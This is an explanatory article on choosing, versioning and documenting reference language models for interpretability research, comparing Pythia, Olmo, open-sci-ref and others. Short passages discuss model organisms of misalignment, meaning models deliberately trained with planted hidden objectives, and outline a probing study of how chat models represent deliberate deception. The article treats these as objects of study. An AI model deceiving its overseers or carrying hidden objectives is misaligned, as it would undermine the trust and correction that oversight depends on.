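# Model organisms for interpretability research and how to version and document them

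## What a reference model is and why researchers want one

A reference model is a neural network that many researchers agree to study in depth so that they can compare and combine their findings. Biologists have studied fruit flies this way for about a century, and they call such a species a model organism. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a network, have borrowed the term. They have been asking which network to adopt since at least 2022 and have not agreed on one, though they now have several good candidates. One of the best documented is Pythia, a family of language models that the non-profit research group EleutherAI released in 2023.

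### Some vocabulary

Nearly all of these networks are language models, which take in text and compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A network's *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A small research model has tens of millions of them. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes while turning an input into an output, so they differ from prompt to prompt while the weights stay the same.

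*Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, batch by batch, to predict a very large body of text. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller and narrower dataset, for instance to turn a pretrained model into a chat assistant. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved at one point in training. A *seed* is the number that starts a random-number generator, which determines the initial weights, the order of the data, or both. The same recipe produces a different set of weights if only the seed changes.

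*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that single neurons in a network often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are patterns in the activations that go with a concept and that change the model's behaviour when strengthened or suppressed. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network trained to split another model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A *circuit* is a set of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) work together to continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt.

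Findings of this kind are about particular weights. A researcher who spends weeks training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one layer of one model learns mostly about that layer, and a colleague who studies a different model has to start again. Sharing a model would avoid much of this duplicated work.

### Fruit flies and mice

*Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), a post by the London AI safety company Conjecture, spells out the comparison with biology. According to the post, biologists choose *Drosophila* (the fruit fly) and mice because other people have already studied them thoroughly, not because the animals are unusually fascinating. Each new project can then build on old results, and better tools are worth the effort of making them. The post summarises conversations among researchers at Conjecture, Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind, and Conjecture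 warns that it might not represent all of their views accurately.

Fly biologists give much the same reasons. In the University of Michigan's *How new discoveries about 'ground plans' for neurons could simplify brain, behavior research* (2026), the neurobiologist Josephine Clowney cites a hundred years of accumulated knowledge and the fly's convenient traits, which simplify experiments and their interpretation. She adds that she studies the fly as "a generic example of 'an animal'", though others in her field might disagree. This last reason deserves particular attention for networks, because a reference model is only worth the trouble if people can learn something about models in general from it.

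The accumulated tools can be very large. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, which Google Research produced with the HHMI Janelia research campus and other partners. Any fly laboratory can now plan experiments around it. Record-keeping also matters. *Which fly is this?*, a page from Virtual Fly Brain, an online atlas of the fly's nervous system, traces the atlas's data to a species and a genetic background, and its electron-microscope volumes to the individual fly. According to the page, a century of fly genetics produced the reagents and reference frames that make it possible for laboratories to compare their data. The equivalent for a language model is training provenance, the record of which data, code, settings and events produced a given checkpoint.

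*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many of the main groups in the field, lists what interpretability would gain from a reference model. Researchers could check new results against earlier work on the same network and design experiments that build on it. The review's biological example is the imaging of neural activity in mice, which is easier because earlier work suggests which proteins to label with fluorescent markers. For a language model, the comparable starting point would be trained SAEs and a list of circuits already described.

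A shared model also lets researchers discover that earlier claims were wrong, which interpretability badly needs. Sharkey and colleagues recount how later work found some simple early circuits unfaithful, meaning that the circuit alone did not behave enough like the whole model. Further tests showed that faithfulness scores depend on how the experimenter intervenes on the network, and that a circuit can match the model well on average over a task but poorly on individual examples. One group argued that a popular method for locating mechanisms could produce illusory ones, and another disputed this. Researchers need access to the network that the original claim was about to argue such questions properly.

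Interpretability researchers have one advantage over fly biologists. Two groups that download the same weights are studying exactly the same individual, whereas two fly laboratories work at best on close relatives. But that individual may be atypical. If ten laboratories agree about one set of weights, their agreement shows that they measured those weights correctly, but not that another training run would have turned out the same way. This is one reason people who want a reference model usually ask for versions trained with several random seeds, and it is the basis for some of the objections to relying on a few models.

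### Two meanings of "model organism"

AI researchers also use "model organism" in another sense. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger et al., 2023) proposed building laboratory demonstrations of the failures that might make advanced AI catastrophic, such as a model that deceives the people training it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic also uses the mouse as a comparison in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, but his point is that researchers create an example of a disease in the laboratory and then try to understand it, whether or not every laboratory uses the same strain.

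A *reference model* is one that many researchers agree to study in depth. It differs from a *fine-tuned model organism*, which somebody has deliberately trained to show a known behaviour, such as a hidden objective, to test methods for finding it. The behaviour is often harmless. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, for example, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food and to bring up submarines in military contexts. These models are useful because the experimenters know which behaviour they trained in, so they can tell when a method misses it.

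A single network can serve both purposes, or at least supply the material for both. Szablewski and colleagues based their main models on OLMo 2 1B, from the Allen Institute for AI, whose whole training pipeline and data are public. They needed these, not just the weights, to compare mixing the planted behaviour into one of the original training stages with adding it at the end. The behaviour was often harder to detect when it was mixed in.

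### What a good reference model would look like

By 2022, interpretability researchers had something like a model organism for image networks. In a post, Conjecture identified it as InceptionV1, an image classifier that researchers had studied in detail, and noted that no equivalent had emerged for transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Conjecture then suggested four things to consider when choosing one.

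- **Size and ease of use.** Large models learn more interesting representations, but most researchers cannot afford to work with them. Conjecture wanted several model systems of different sizes, all of them open source so that independent researchers could study them too.
- **Several seeds.** Scientists repeat experiments in order to make statistical claims, and the equivalent here is several instances of the same model from different seeds. The post conceded that cost might restrict this to small models.
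- **Replicable training.** A model should come with many checkpoints and a record of which data went into each training step, so that others can repeat the training exactly and study how a mechanism forms.
- **Ease of interpretation against typicality.** Some designs appear easier to interpret than others. The post's example is SoLU networks, which use an unusual activation function. Production models mostly do not use it, so findings on a SoLU network might not carry over.

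The items on this list conflict with each other. Each extra seed requires another training run, which costs the most for the large models whose internals are most interesting. The fourth item is a trade-off with no recommended setting, and the list gives no thresholds for how many seeds or checkpoints would be enough.

Sharkey and colleagues restated the criteria in 2025, describing the ideal network as open source, cheap and easy to use, and representative of a broad range of systems and phenomena. It should also have a replicable training process with open training data, and exist in several instances with different seeds. Open data is now an explicit criterion, and representativeness is still listed but ease of interpretation is not. The overlap between the two lists is not independent confirmation, because Lee Sharkey, the review's first author, also co-wrote the Conjecture post, and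 the review cites that post for the criteria.

The review also reported that researchers "lack consensus" on which networks to use. It found that they had mostly used models that met only some of the criteria, such as a small transformer that does modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, like hours on a clock) or GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 takes little compute to run and is open to inspection, but OpenAI did not publish its training data or a series of checkpoints, so it is of little help for studying how a circuit formed during training.

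Work from 2026 has not settled the question, and Barez and colleagues describe the field's scope and standards as still evolving. Researchers choose models to suit each study. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses checkpoints from Pythia, GPT-2, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) studies models' tendency to go along with the user. It uses 13 checkpoints from five lineages (OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral) because the study required both base models and fine-tuned descendants of the same weights.

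A few papers are too small a sample to settle the matter, but they suggest that much of the research on training uses fully open model families. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) name Pythia, OLMo and Hugging Face's SmolLM as examples of the most open models in existence, since all three come with data, training code and checkpoints as well as weights. Perhaps the field should settle on a short list of reference models, much as biologists use *E. coli*, flies, mice and macaques for different purposes. It would be a problem if every group picked a different model and their results could not be compared.

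### Pythia in outline

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built *Pythia*, a suite (a family of models trained to one design) for scientific use, and put consistency ahead of performance. The original suite has eight sizes: 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed, which makes 16 models. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, with the same data in the same order for every size that used the same version of the dataset. The deduplicated Pile holds only 207 billion tokens, so those models went through it about one and a half times. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one at initialisation, ten at doubling intervals from step 1 to step 512, and one every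 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. The team also released the training code and a script that reconstructs the contents of every batch. By the 2022 criteria, the obvious gap was seeds, since the original release had only one run for each combination of size and dataset, though later work added more runs.

### Four levels of reproduction

Michaelov and colleagues report that scores on one test of identifying prime numbers differed by as much as 60% before and after OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023. Neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available, so nobody can repeat the work on them. Published weights remove this obstacle, as long as someone keeps a copy. But people use "reproduce" for at least four different tasks, and published weights don't make all of them possible.

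| Level | What the second group does | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing | Recalculates the published statistics from saved results | Raw results for each prompt or feature; the script that produced the statistics; a note of anything the first group left out |
| Re-running | Repeats the analysis on the released weights | The exact checkpoint and tokenizer; the prompts or dataset; the analysis code with its settings and seeds; software versions, numerical precision and hardware |
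| Retraining | Trains the model again from its recipe | The training data in its exact order; training code, architecture and hyperparameters; seeds; software and hardware; a log of interruptions and changes |
| Retesting | Checks the claim on other seeds or other models | The claim in a form that does not depend on one model's layer or feature numbers; the full procedure; the result that would count against it; comparable models |

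Recomputing takes little work but catches only errors in the last step, such as a wrong average or a missing group of prompts. It is impossible if the first group saved only a chart. Biderman and colleagues released Pythia's raw benchmark scores and evaluation code, which are enough for recomputing.

Most people who praise open weights seem to have re-running in mind, which is harder than it sounds. Michaelov and colleagues point out that software versions, hardware and quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision) can all change a model's behaviour, and they advise researchers to note where and when they downloaded a model. The analysis can also introduce randomness. An SAE is itself a trained network with its own seed, so two groups with the same weights and prompts can end up with different lists of features. Barez and colleagues list this instability across seeds among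 the known failures of SAEs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates SAEs as failing on reproducibility, but passes probing, which trains a simple classifier to read a property off a model's activations.

Retraining requires the most records and by far the most money. Few groups will ever retrain a large model in full, but they can rerun part of its training if the developers saved the *training state*, which is everything needed to continue a run exactly: the weights, the optimizer's running statistics, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the place in the data. Biderman and colleagues used such a restart to test where gender bias comes from. They restored the weights and optimizer state of four of the deduplicated Pythia models from 21 billion tokens before the end of training, then ran the remaining 7% again on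 the same text with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. They also restarted the 1.4-billion-parameter model from 63 billion tokens before the end. Measured bias fell on a targeted benchmark. Because the rest of the data stayed the same, they could attribute the change to the pronouns much more safely than if they had compared two models with different training sets.

Retesting checks whether a finding holds for more than one network. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) applied the same analysis, with the same prompts and code, to seven checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and eleven of Apertus 8B, another open model with documented training. Accuracy rose over training in both models, but the study's summary measure of depth within the network fell in OLMo 3 and rose in Apertus. A researcher who had looked only at OLMo 3 might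 have reported the fall as a general trend. The two results don't clearly contradict each other, because the OLMo 3 checkpoints include two later training stages that the Apertus ones do not. We can know this only because both developers documented their training stages.

A result can meet one of the four levels without meeting another. A claim can hold on ten other models even though the original script is lost, and a flawless re-run can confirm a result that occurs with only one seed. A paper that describes its results as reproducible should therefore state which of the four levels applies.

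## Choosing a reference model for a study

No released model comes with everything on Conjecture's wish list, so a researcher has to decide which records a study can do without, given the claim it makes. A study of when a circuit appears during training needs checkpoints and the data used to train them, but it can use a model that answers questions badly. A researcher studying deception needs a model capable of deceiving, and might accept one without checkpoints.

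### Pythia's test for a scientific suite

Biderman and colleagues looked for a suitable suite in 2023, found none and built their own. In *Pythia* they set three conditions for a suite meant for science:

- **Public access.** Anyone can download the models, and the developers trained them on public data.
- **Training provenance.** The developers release intermediate checkpoints, train every model on the data in the same order, and make it possible to link each checkpoint to the exact data that came before it. They also document the procedure and the hyperparameters (settings such as batch size and learning rate).
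- **Consistency across scale.** The sizes share their design decisions, span several orders of magnitude and reasonably follow common practice for state-of-the-art large models.

Biderman and colleagues then scored six existing families. GPT-2 got full marks for public weights, but OpenAI had released only one checkpoint of each model. OPT, Meta's family, was credited with two checkpoints because the scoring used the lowest count among a family's models. Meta had saved more but kept most of them private, along with the training dataset. BLOOM, a large multilingual family, did better, with eight checkpoints and a dataset that researchers could apply to use, though its developers would not promise to keep all of it available indefinitely. The order of BLOOM's data was mostly known, but when a training run diverged, the team rewound it and skipped the text involved without documenting the change.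 As a result, the BLOOM models differ slightly in what they trained on.

Pythia meets every criterion in this test, unsurprisingly, since its developers wrote the test and built the suite to match. But the test leaves gaps, with no requirement for multiple seeds, post-training (the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant), or existing interpretability tools. Biderman and colleagues considered training with multiple seeds but decided against it, estimating that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million in compute.

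A suite that met the third condition in 2023 can also stop meeting it as common practice changes. Pythia's developers trained each model in a single stage on one dataset, but many developers now train in several stages with different data and then add post-training. Pythia still compares well on range of sizes, though. Its largest model has about 170 times as many parameters as its smallest, compared with about 13 times for open-sci-ref, a newer suite of small models, and under 5 times for Olmo 3.

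### The candidates in late 2026

For larger models with open data, the main candidate is Olmo (formerly spelled OLMo), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Olmo 3 came out in November 2025 in 7B and 32B parameter sizes. The release includes all the training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by a member of the team. Olmo 3.1 followed with new 32B models. Data Phoenix describes a tool, OlmoTrace, that traces a model's behaviour back to specific training data.

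For a study that builds on known language-model circuits, Olmo 3 is probably a better choice than Olmo Hybrid, the newest Olmo language model, unless the study is about recurrent layers. Researchers have described most of those circuits in ordinary transformers, whereas Olmo Hybrid combines transformer attention with linear recurrent layers. Ai2 introduced Olmo Hybrid, a fully open 7B model, in March 2026, and its news list shows no newer Olmo language model up to November.

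Two other releases are worth considering. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss family of models that handle images and text. Its developers list every training dataset, with reproducible versions and licences, and give each post-training stage its own repository. Users must agree to an acceptable-use policy to download the final models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) covers a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. Its developers release checkpoints from six training stages, configurations, data mixtures and code.

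Gemma, from Google, and Qwen, from Alibaba, are the usual choices for people who want a capable model and don't need to know what it was trained on. Both have open weights and public SAEs, but neither developer discloses its pretraining data. In the table, a dash means that the answer is unclear from the developers' accounts and the studies named in this section.

| Model | Sizes | Checkpoints | Seeds | Data released | Data order known | Logs | Interpretability tools |
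|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124M | 1 | 1 | No | No | No | Many published circuits; SAEs |
| Pythia | Eight, 70M to 12B | 154 per model | 1 at first, more later | Yes | Yes, batch by batch | — | SAEs for some sizes; a script that reads out any batch |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | 7B, 32B | Many, from each stage | — | Yes | — | Yes | OlmoTrace |
| open-sci-ref 0.01 | 0.13B, 0.4B, 1.3B, 1.7B | All intermediate ones | — | Yes, public datasets | — | Yes | Benchmark scores for every checkpoint |
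| Apertus 1.5 | Two final models | The major ones, plus post-training stages | — | Yes | — | — | — |
| Gemma, Qwen | Many | Mainly final models | 1 | No | No | No | Public SAEs |

Three other model families are worth considering. LLM360 has two 7B models with relatively dense checkpoints: Amber, trained mostly on natural language, and Crystal, trained mostly on code. They suit studies of how the data mixture affects a model. SmolLM3, from Hugging Face, has a 3B base model with documented boundaries between its three training stages. GeekWire also counts Stanford's Marin among the fully open models.

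Models with the same name can have different weights. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* uses checkpoints of "GPT-2 small" up to step 400,000, but OpenAI released only the finished model. The checkpoints must come from someone else's retraining, most likely the Mistral suite, which Biderman and colleagues mention as an example of models trained with several seeds. A circuit found in particular attention heads of OpenAI's GPT-2 may not be in the same heads of the retrained model.

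### open-sci-ref: one design, many datasets

Pythia varies model size while holding the data fixed, whereas Open-sci-ref varies both. *Open-sci-ref 0.01* (Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues, 2025) describes one transformer design trained at four sizes, from 0.13 billion to 1.7 billion parameters, on eight public datasets: C4, the Pile, SlimPajama, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-baseline, Nemotron-CC-HQ, CommonCorpus and the English part of HPLT 2.0. According to LAION's *Open-sci-ref 0.01 release* (2025), every dataset has models trained on 300 billion tokens, but only DCLM-baseline, FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC-HQ have models trained on 1 trillion, and only C4 has models trained on 50 billion.

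The developers of open-sci-ref built the suite to compare datasets, but it is also useful for interpretability. The 300-billion-token models of any one size differ only in their dataset, so researchers can check whether a circuit appears regardless of the training data. Layers are also easier to compare across sizes than in Pythia, because all four open-sci-ref sizes have 22 or 24 layers. Pythia's models range from 6 to 36 layers, which makes it hard to decide which layer of a small model corresponds to layer 20 of a large one. The open-sci-ref models trained on the Pile have the same dataset, tokenizer and training length (about 300 billion tokens) as Pythia but a different architecture, so they are good for retesting Pythia findings.

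Two features of open-sci-ref can complicate interpretability studies. The first is its learning rate, which stays constant for most of the run and then falls to zero over the last 20% of training. In the 300-billion-token runs, benchmark scores climb sharply from about 240 billion tokens, when this cooldown begins. A researcher who found a circuit strengthening at that point might attribute this to the data, but the learning rate schedule is the more likely cause. The second is that open-sci-ref uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the input and vectors back into token scores at the output. Pythia uses two separate matrices because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretability easier.

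The comparison between datasets is not neutral either, as *open-sci-ref-0.01* (2025) acknowledges in its current version. The team tuned the training recipe on C4 and FineWeb-Edu with 1.3B models and applied it to the other datasets without retuning, so it may suit C4 and FineWeb-Edu better. The shared tokenizer may also encode some kinds of text more efficiently than others.

The current version of the paper describes open-sci-ref 0.02, with nine datasets, and its scores differ from those in the first version. In the first version, the 1.7B model trained on a trillion tokens of DCLM had an average score of 0.57 and scored 0.24 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 0.25. In the current version, a model with the same description has scores of 0.64 and 0.40. Readers can't tell from the scores alone whether the weights or the evaluation changed, so anyone using the suite should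 say which version they mean.

### From the claim to the model

Deciding what claim to test before choosing a model is safer and doesn't take long. Researchers often seem to pick a model first and then look for something to study in it.

1. **Write down the claim and the result that would count against it.** "GPT-2 small has a circuit for this task" and "transformers learn this task before that one" need very different evidence.
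2. **List the records the claim cannot do without.** A claim about how a finished model works needs only the weights. A claim about timing needs checkpoints, and a claim that some text caused a change needs the data order as well. A claim about transformers in general needs several seeds and preferably a second family. A claim about post-training needs a checkpoint from each stage.
3. **Cross out every model that lacks one of them.** Records that would merely be nice to have should not count at this point, or nothing will be left.
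4. **Check that the model can do the task.** Pythia's 12B model gets 22% on LogiQA, a four-option test of logical reasoning, which is no better than guessing. A search inside it for the mechanism that solves such problems would be a search for something that probably isn't there.
5. **Inspect the files.** *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that 10 of 40 BLOOM checkpoints were byte-identical duplicates. The team could not tell which step each pair really belonged to, so it threw out all ten and lost a quarter of its series. Comparing file hashes would reveal this in an afternoon.
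6. **Of the models left, prefer the one that people have studied most.** If two are about equal, take the cheaper one.
7. **Choose a second model for retesting before seeing any results.** Otherwise it is tempting to pick whichever one agrees.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which models acquire skills, is a practical example of step 4. Its team chose OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Amber, Crystal and Pythia because they wanted dense checkpoints and larger sizes. They left out Pythia models below 410 million parameters because these performed poorly. That was right for their question, but the small models can still suit other studies, as the first example below shows.

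If no existing model passes step 3, the researcher can train a small one. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes new training runs of a 31-million-parameter model on Pythia's pre-shuffled data, which EleutherAI distributes, and the team released the resulting checkpoints. Training a small model can take little compute. Open-sci-ref's smallest model took about 158 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips for 50 billion tokens, compared with 72,300 GPU-hours for Pythia's 12B model.

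### Example: when a circuit forms

Suppose a researcher studying when the induction circuit forms suspects that it takes the same number of training tokens in models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. A clear difference between sizes would count against this claim.

A study of how models learn to copy repeated sequences needs many checkpoints from early in training and several model sizes that share a design and training data. The usual test is to give the model a string of random tokens twice and measure how much better it predicts the second copy. Even very small transformers can learn to predict the second copy better, so the study doesn't need a highly capable model.

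A study of how a circuit forms can't use GPT-2 small, Gemma or Qwen, because they lack early checkpoints. Olmo 3 has a long series of checkpoints, but *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* lists none between step 0 and step 1,000, where it lists ten for Pythia. If the circuit forms in the first few billion tokens, most of its formation may fall in that gap. Olmo 3 also has no model under 7 billion parameters.

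A researcher studying when a circuit forms during training should use Pythia. Every model size uses a batch of 2,097,152 tokens, so a given step number stands for the same amount of text in all of them. The checkpoint at step 512 comes after about 1.07 billion tokens and the next, at step 1,000, after about 2.1 billion. Later checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart. These gaps limit how precisely the researcher can date the circuit. If its test score jumps between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the researcher can report only that it formed somewhere between 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens.

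If the jump comes at the same step in every model size, that supports the claim but doesn't explain the timing. All the sizes train on the same data in the same order, and their learning-rate schedules have the same shape, so either the data or the schedule could be responsible. Pythia's batch records let the researcher see exactly which text came before the jump. The later PolyPythias runs, which repeat the smaller models with other seeds, would help to distinguish a coincidence in the data from something more general.

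The second model could come from the open-sci-ref runs on the Pile, which would test whether the timing depends on Pythia's architecture if their checkpoints are dense enough early in training. OLMo 2 1B is another option, because Ai2 keeps a separate repository of its early checkpoints. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used those checkpoints to follow what a model's activations encode during training. The paper lists PyTorch's backend for Apple chips among its software, so this kind of work doesn't always need a data centre.

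### Example: how an instruction-tuned model represents deception

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chat model's activations distinguish a deliberate falsehood from an honest mistake, and whether post-training created the difference. The researcher might claim that the final model has an activation pattern that separates the two and that the base model does not. Finding the same pattern in the base model would count against the claim that post-training created it. If the pattern also appeared for honest mistakes, it would be tracking falsehood rather than deception, and the claim that it separates the two would fail.

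A researcher could ask the model factual questions in a neutral way, keep those it reliably gets right, and then ask them again while giving the model a reason to mislead, such as an instruction to play a dishonest salesman. The false answers from this second round would form one set. The other would contain false answers to questions the model could not answer correctly even when asked neutrally. The researcher would then test whether a probe can distinguish the two sets using the model's activations.

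Pythia is a poor choice for this. EleutherAI released only base models, which continue text rather than follow instructions, and the small ones get so much wrong that a false answer usually reflects a lack of knowledge. A researcher could fine-tune one to chat, but this would not add the missing knowledge. The 154 checkpoints, which were the deciding factor in the previous example, are almost no use here.

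Testing the claim requires a capable model with a checkpoint after each post-training stage, such as Olmo 3 7B. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models respond to different varieties of a language, lists four checkpoints: the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, a version after direct preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse answers), and the final Instruct model. It also pins each one to a snapshot hash, so another laboratory can fetch the same files. Running the probe on all four would show at which stage the pattern appears. If it appears after preference training, the researcher can search the published preference data for examples that might have taught it. But the base model won't follow the salesman instruction properly, so it needs prompts in a different format, and the format alone could change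 the activations.

A small change in the claim calls for a different model. If the researcher only wants to know whether such a pattern exists in a good chat model, the post-training stages don't matter, so Gemma or Qwen would do, and their public SAEs would save some work. If the question is whether step-by-step reasoning changes how deception looks inside the model, Apertus 1.5 is convenient. *Apertus 1.5* explains that "thinking" is a setting in the request rather than a separate model, so the researcher can compare identical weights with thinking on and off.

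The researcher could retest on Tülu 3 8B, which has similar training stages but starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, so agreement between it and Olmo would be hard to attribute to Olmo's pretraining. But there is no known correct answer for where either model represents deception, so the researcher would first want to check that the probe works at all by trying it on a model with a known, planted deception.

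### Do small, old models teach anything about frontier ones?

Many people would object to the first example because GPT-2 dates from 2019, Pythia dates from 2023, and nobody worries about what either might do. If the aim is to understand the systems that companies now deploy, years of careful work on a 160-million-parameter model may be spent on the wrong model.

An effect that looks small in a small reference model can be large in bigger models from the same suite. Biderman and colleagues tested whether Pythia models multiply better when the numbers in the problem are common in the training data. With four worked examples in the prompt, the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers grew from 2.8 points at step 13,000 to 8.6 at the end of training in the 160M model, and from 13.2 to 75.6 in the 12B model. A researcher with only the 160M model would have called the effect minor. The 1B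 model would not have been much more informative, since its gap ended at 12.8 points, while the 2.8B model's reached 66.

The current version of *open-sci-ref-0.01* includes a similar case. MixtureVitae, a dataset of mostly permissively licensed text, ranks near the bottom when used to train 0.13B models but is competitive when used to train 1.7B models. The other datasets roughly keep their ranks. Small-model results therefore usually carry over in this comparison, but they aren't enough to identify the exception.

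The second half of the objection is that a fixed choice can steer the field. Researchers will tune their tools to the chosen model's quirks and write papers about whatever it can do. In Pythia, for example, the attention and feedforward layers in each block run in parallel rather than in sequence. Its developers used this layout at every size for consistency, even though the general advice was to avoid it in models under 6 billion parameters. A circuit found in Pythia might depend on this layout. This half of the objection seems plausible to me only as a risk, because nobody has measured how much harm such a choice has done.

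Interpretability researchers often study weak models even when better ones are available. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) recorded the largest open-weight model studied in each of 184 papers from a survey of interpretability research. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored above 40% on MMLU, although much better open models were available by then. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that this was partly due to engineering and infrastructure challenges. For instance, a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory just to run.

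That explanation is reasonable, but the same paper introduces a service that removes the obstacle, so its authors had some incentive to find one. Their count doesn't show whether researchers were unable to use a larger model or preferred a small one with known circuits. It also describes the field as it was in 2024.

Practice in 2026 looks more mixed. The studies in this section use models from 31 million parameters (*Learning to Read Out*) to 32 billion (*Answering in the User's Variety*), and several combine Pythia with an Olmo model of 7 billion parameters or more. Most of the studies needed public checkpoints, so they aren't a random sample and can't be used to update the 60.6% figure. But they show that a researcher who wants open training records no longer has to use a very small model.

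Researchers have good reason to use small models for some claims. Studying how a circuit forms during training requires checkpoints, whatever the model's size. A suite with many sizes also lets researchers see whether a finding grows, shrinks or vanishes with scale, as Pythia did for multiplication. But this only works within the suite's range. A researcher who had stopped at 1B would have seen a nearly flat trend and wrongly extended it to 2.8B, and extrapolating beyond 12B could lead to the same error.

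Working directly on capable models makes the most sense when the behaviour exists only in them, as with sustained deception or long chains of reasoning. Access to these models is easier than it was. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NDIF, a service designed for models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. It keeps large models loaded on shared machines, and researchers send it experiments written with a library called NNsight instead of hosting the weights themselves. However, researchers usually don't have the training record for these models, and without it they can't trace a behaviour to its source.

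Most researchers are not studying frontier models. The flagship models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in November 2026 are all closed-weight, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so outsiders have to study stand-ins. Olmo is a closer stand-in than Pythia, and it may stay close because Ai2 now also aims its models at real-world use, as GeekWire reports. But a developer who wants to compete has reason to change the training recipe with every release, which makes it harder to compare findings from one year to the next.

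On balance, the objection is a good argument against having one permanent reference model, but a weak argument against having any. Pythia is still the best choice for studying how mechanisms form in small transformers, and a paper that uses it should limit its claims to small transformers. For claims about how assistants behave, Olmo 3 or a capable open-weight model is a better place to start, even though fewer people have studied its internals.

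## Fixing and recording hyperparameters, software, logs and hardware

Pythia is useful for studying how mechanisms form because EleutherAI trained all its sizes in nearly the same way. If a circuit appears in the 160M model but not in the 70M one, a researcher can attribute this to size only if little else changed between the two runs. But EleutherAI had to vary some settings with size, changed the number format of one model after a failed run, and apparently left a line out of the configuration of at least one other model.

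### What Pythia holds constant

Batch size is the amount of text a model processes before each update to its weights. Biderman and colleagues trained every Pythia model with batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, keeping the size the same for consistency. The usual advice in 2023 was to use smaller batches for small models because training might not converge otherwise, but they had no convergence problems. The large batch also made training faster, since they could spread the 70M model over 32 GPUs instead of the 4 they estimated for a GPT-3-style batch.

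Step numbers are therefore comparable across sizes, but *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), a study of six Pythia sizes, cautions that equal steps do not mean equal loss, computation or training progress. Excluding embeddings (the matrices that convert between tokens and vectors), the 12B model has about 600 times as many parameters as the 70M model, so its training has used several hundred times as much computation by any given step.

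All the models also use the same kind of attention, the same method of encoding position and no dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). Their embeddings are untied, meaning that the input and output matrices are separate. In the 70M model, these two matrices hold about 51 million of the 70 million parameters. From the 70M model to the 160M model, the total parameter count a little more than doubles, but the count without embeddings grows 4.5 times. A paper that plots a result against model size should therefore state whether its count includes embeddings.

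Keeping settings consistent across sizes seems to have done little harm to Pythia's performance. Its models score about as well as OPT models of the same size, even though Biderman and colleagues expected some of their choices to hurt the smaller ones. However, the same setting can suit one size better than another. If a batch of two million tokens is ideal at 12B and poor at 70M, part of the difference between those models comes from how well the batch size suits each one. Tuning each size separately gives each model a fairer chance but changes several settings at once. For interpretability, the constant recipe is usually better because a reader can see what stayed the same. EleutherAI trained the whole suite a second time because batch sizes and learning-rate schedules were uneven in the first release.

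### What still varies with size

Larger models generally need a lower learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The peak rates below come from the README of Pythia's code repository, which Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, has copied. The GPU counts come from Biderman and colleagues.

| Model | Layers × width | Peak learning rate | GPUs | Copies of the model sharing each batch |
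|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 × 512 | 0.001 | 32 | 32 |
| 160M | 12 × 768 | 0.0006 | 32 | 32 |
| 410M | 24 × 1,024 | 0.0003 | 32 | 32 |
| 1B | 16 × 2,048 | 0.0003 | 64 | 64 |
| 1.4B | 24 × 2,048 | 0.0002 | 64 | 64 |
| 2.8B | 32 × 2,560 | 0.00016 | 64 | 64 |
| 6.9B | 32 × 4,096 | 0.00012 | 128 | 64 |
| 12B | 36 × 5,120 | 0.00012 | 256 | 64 |

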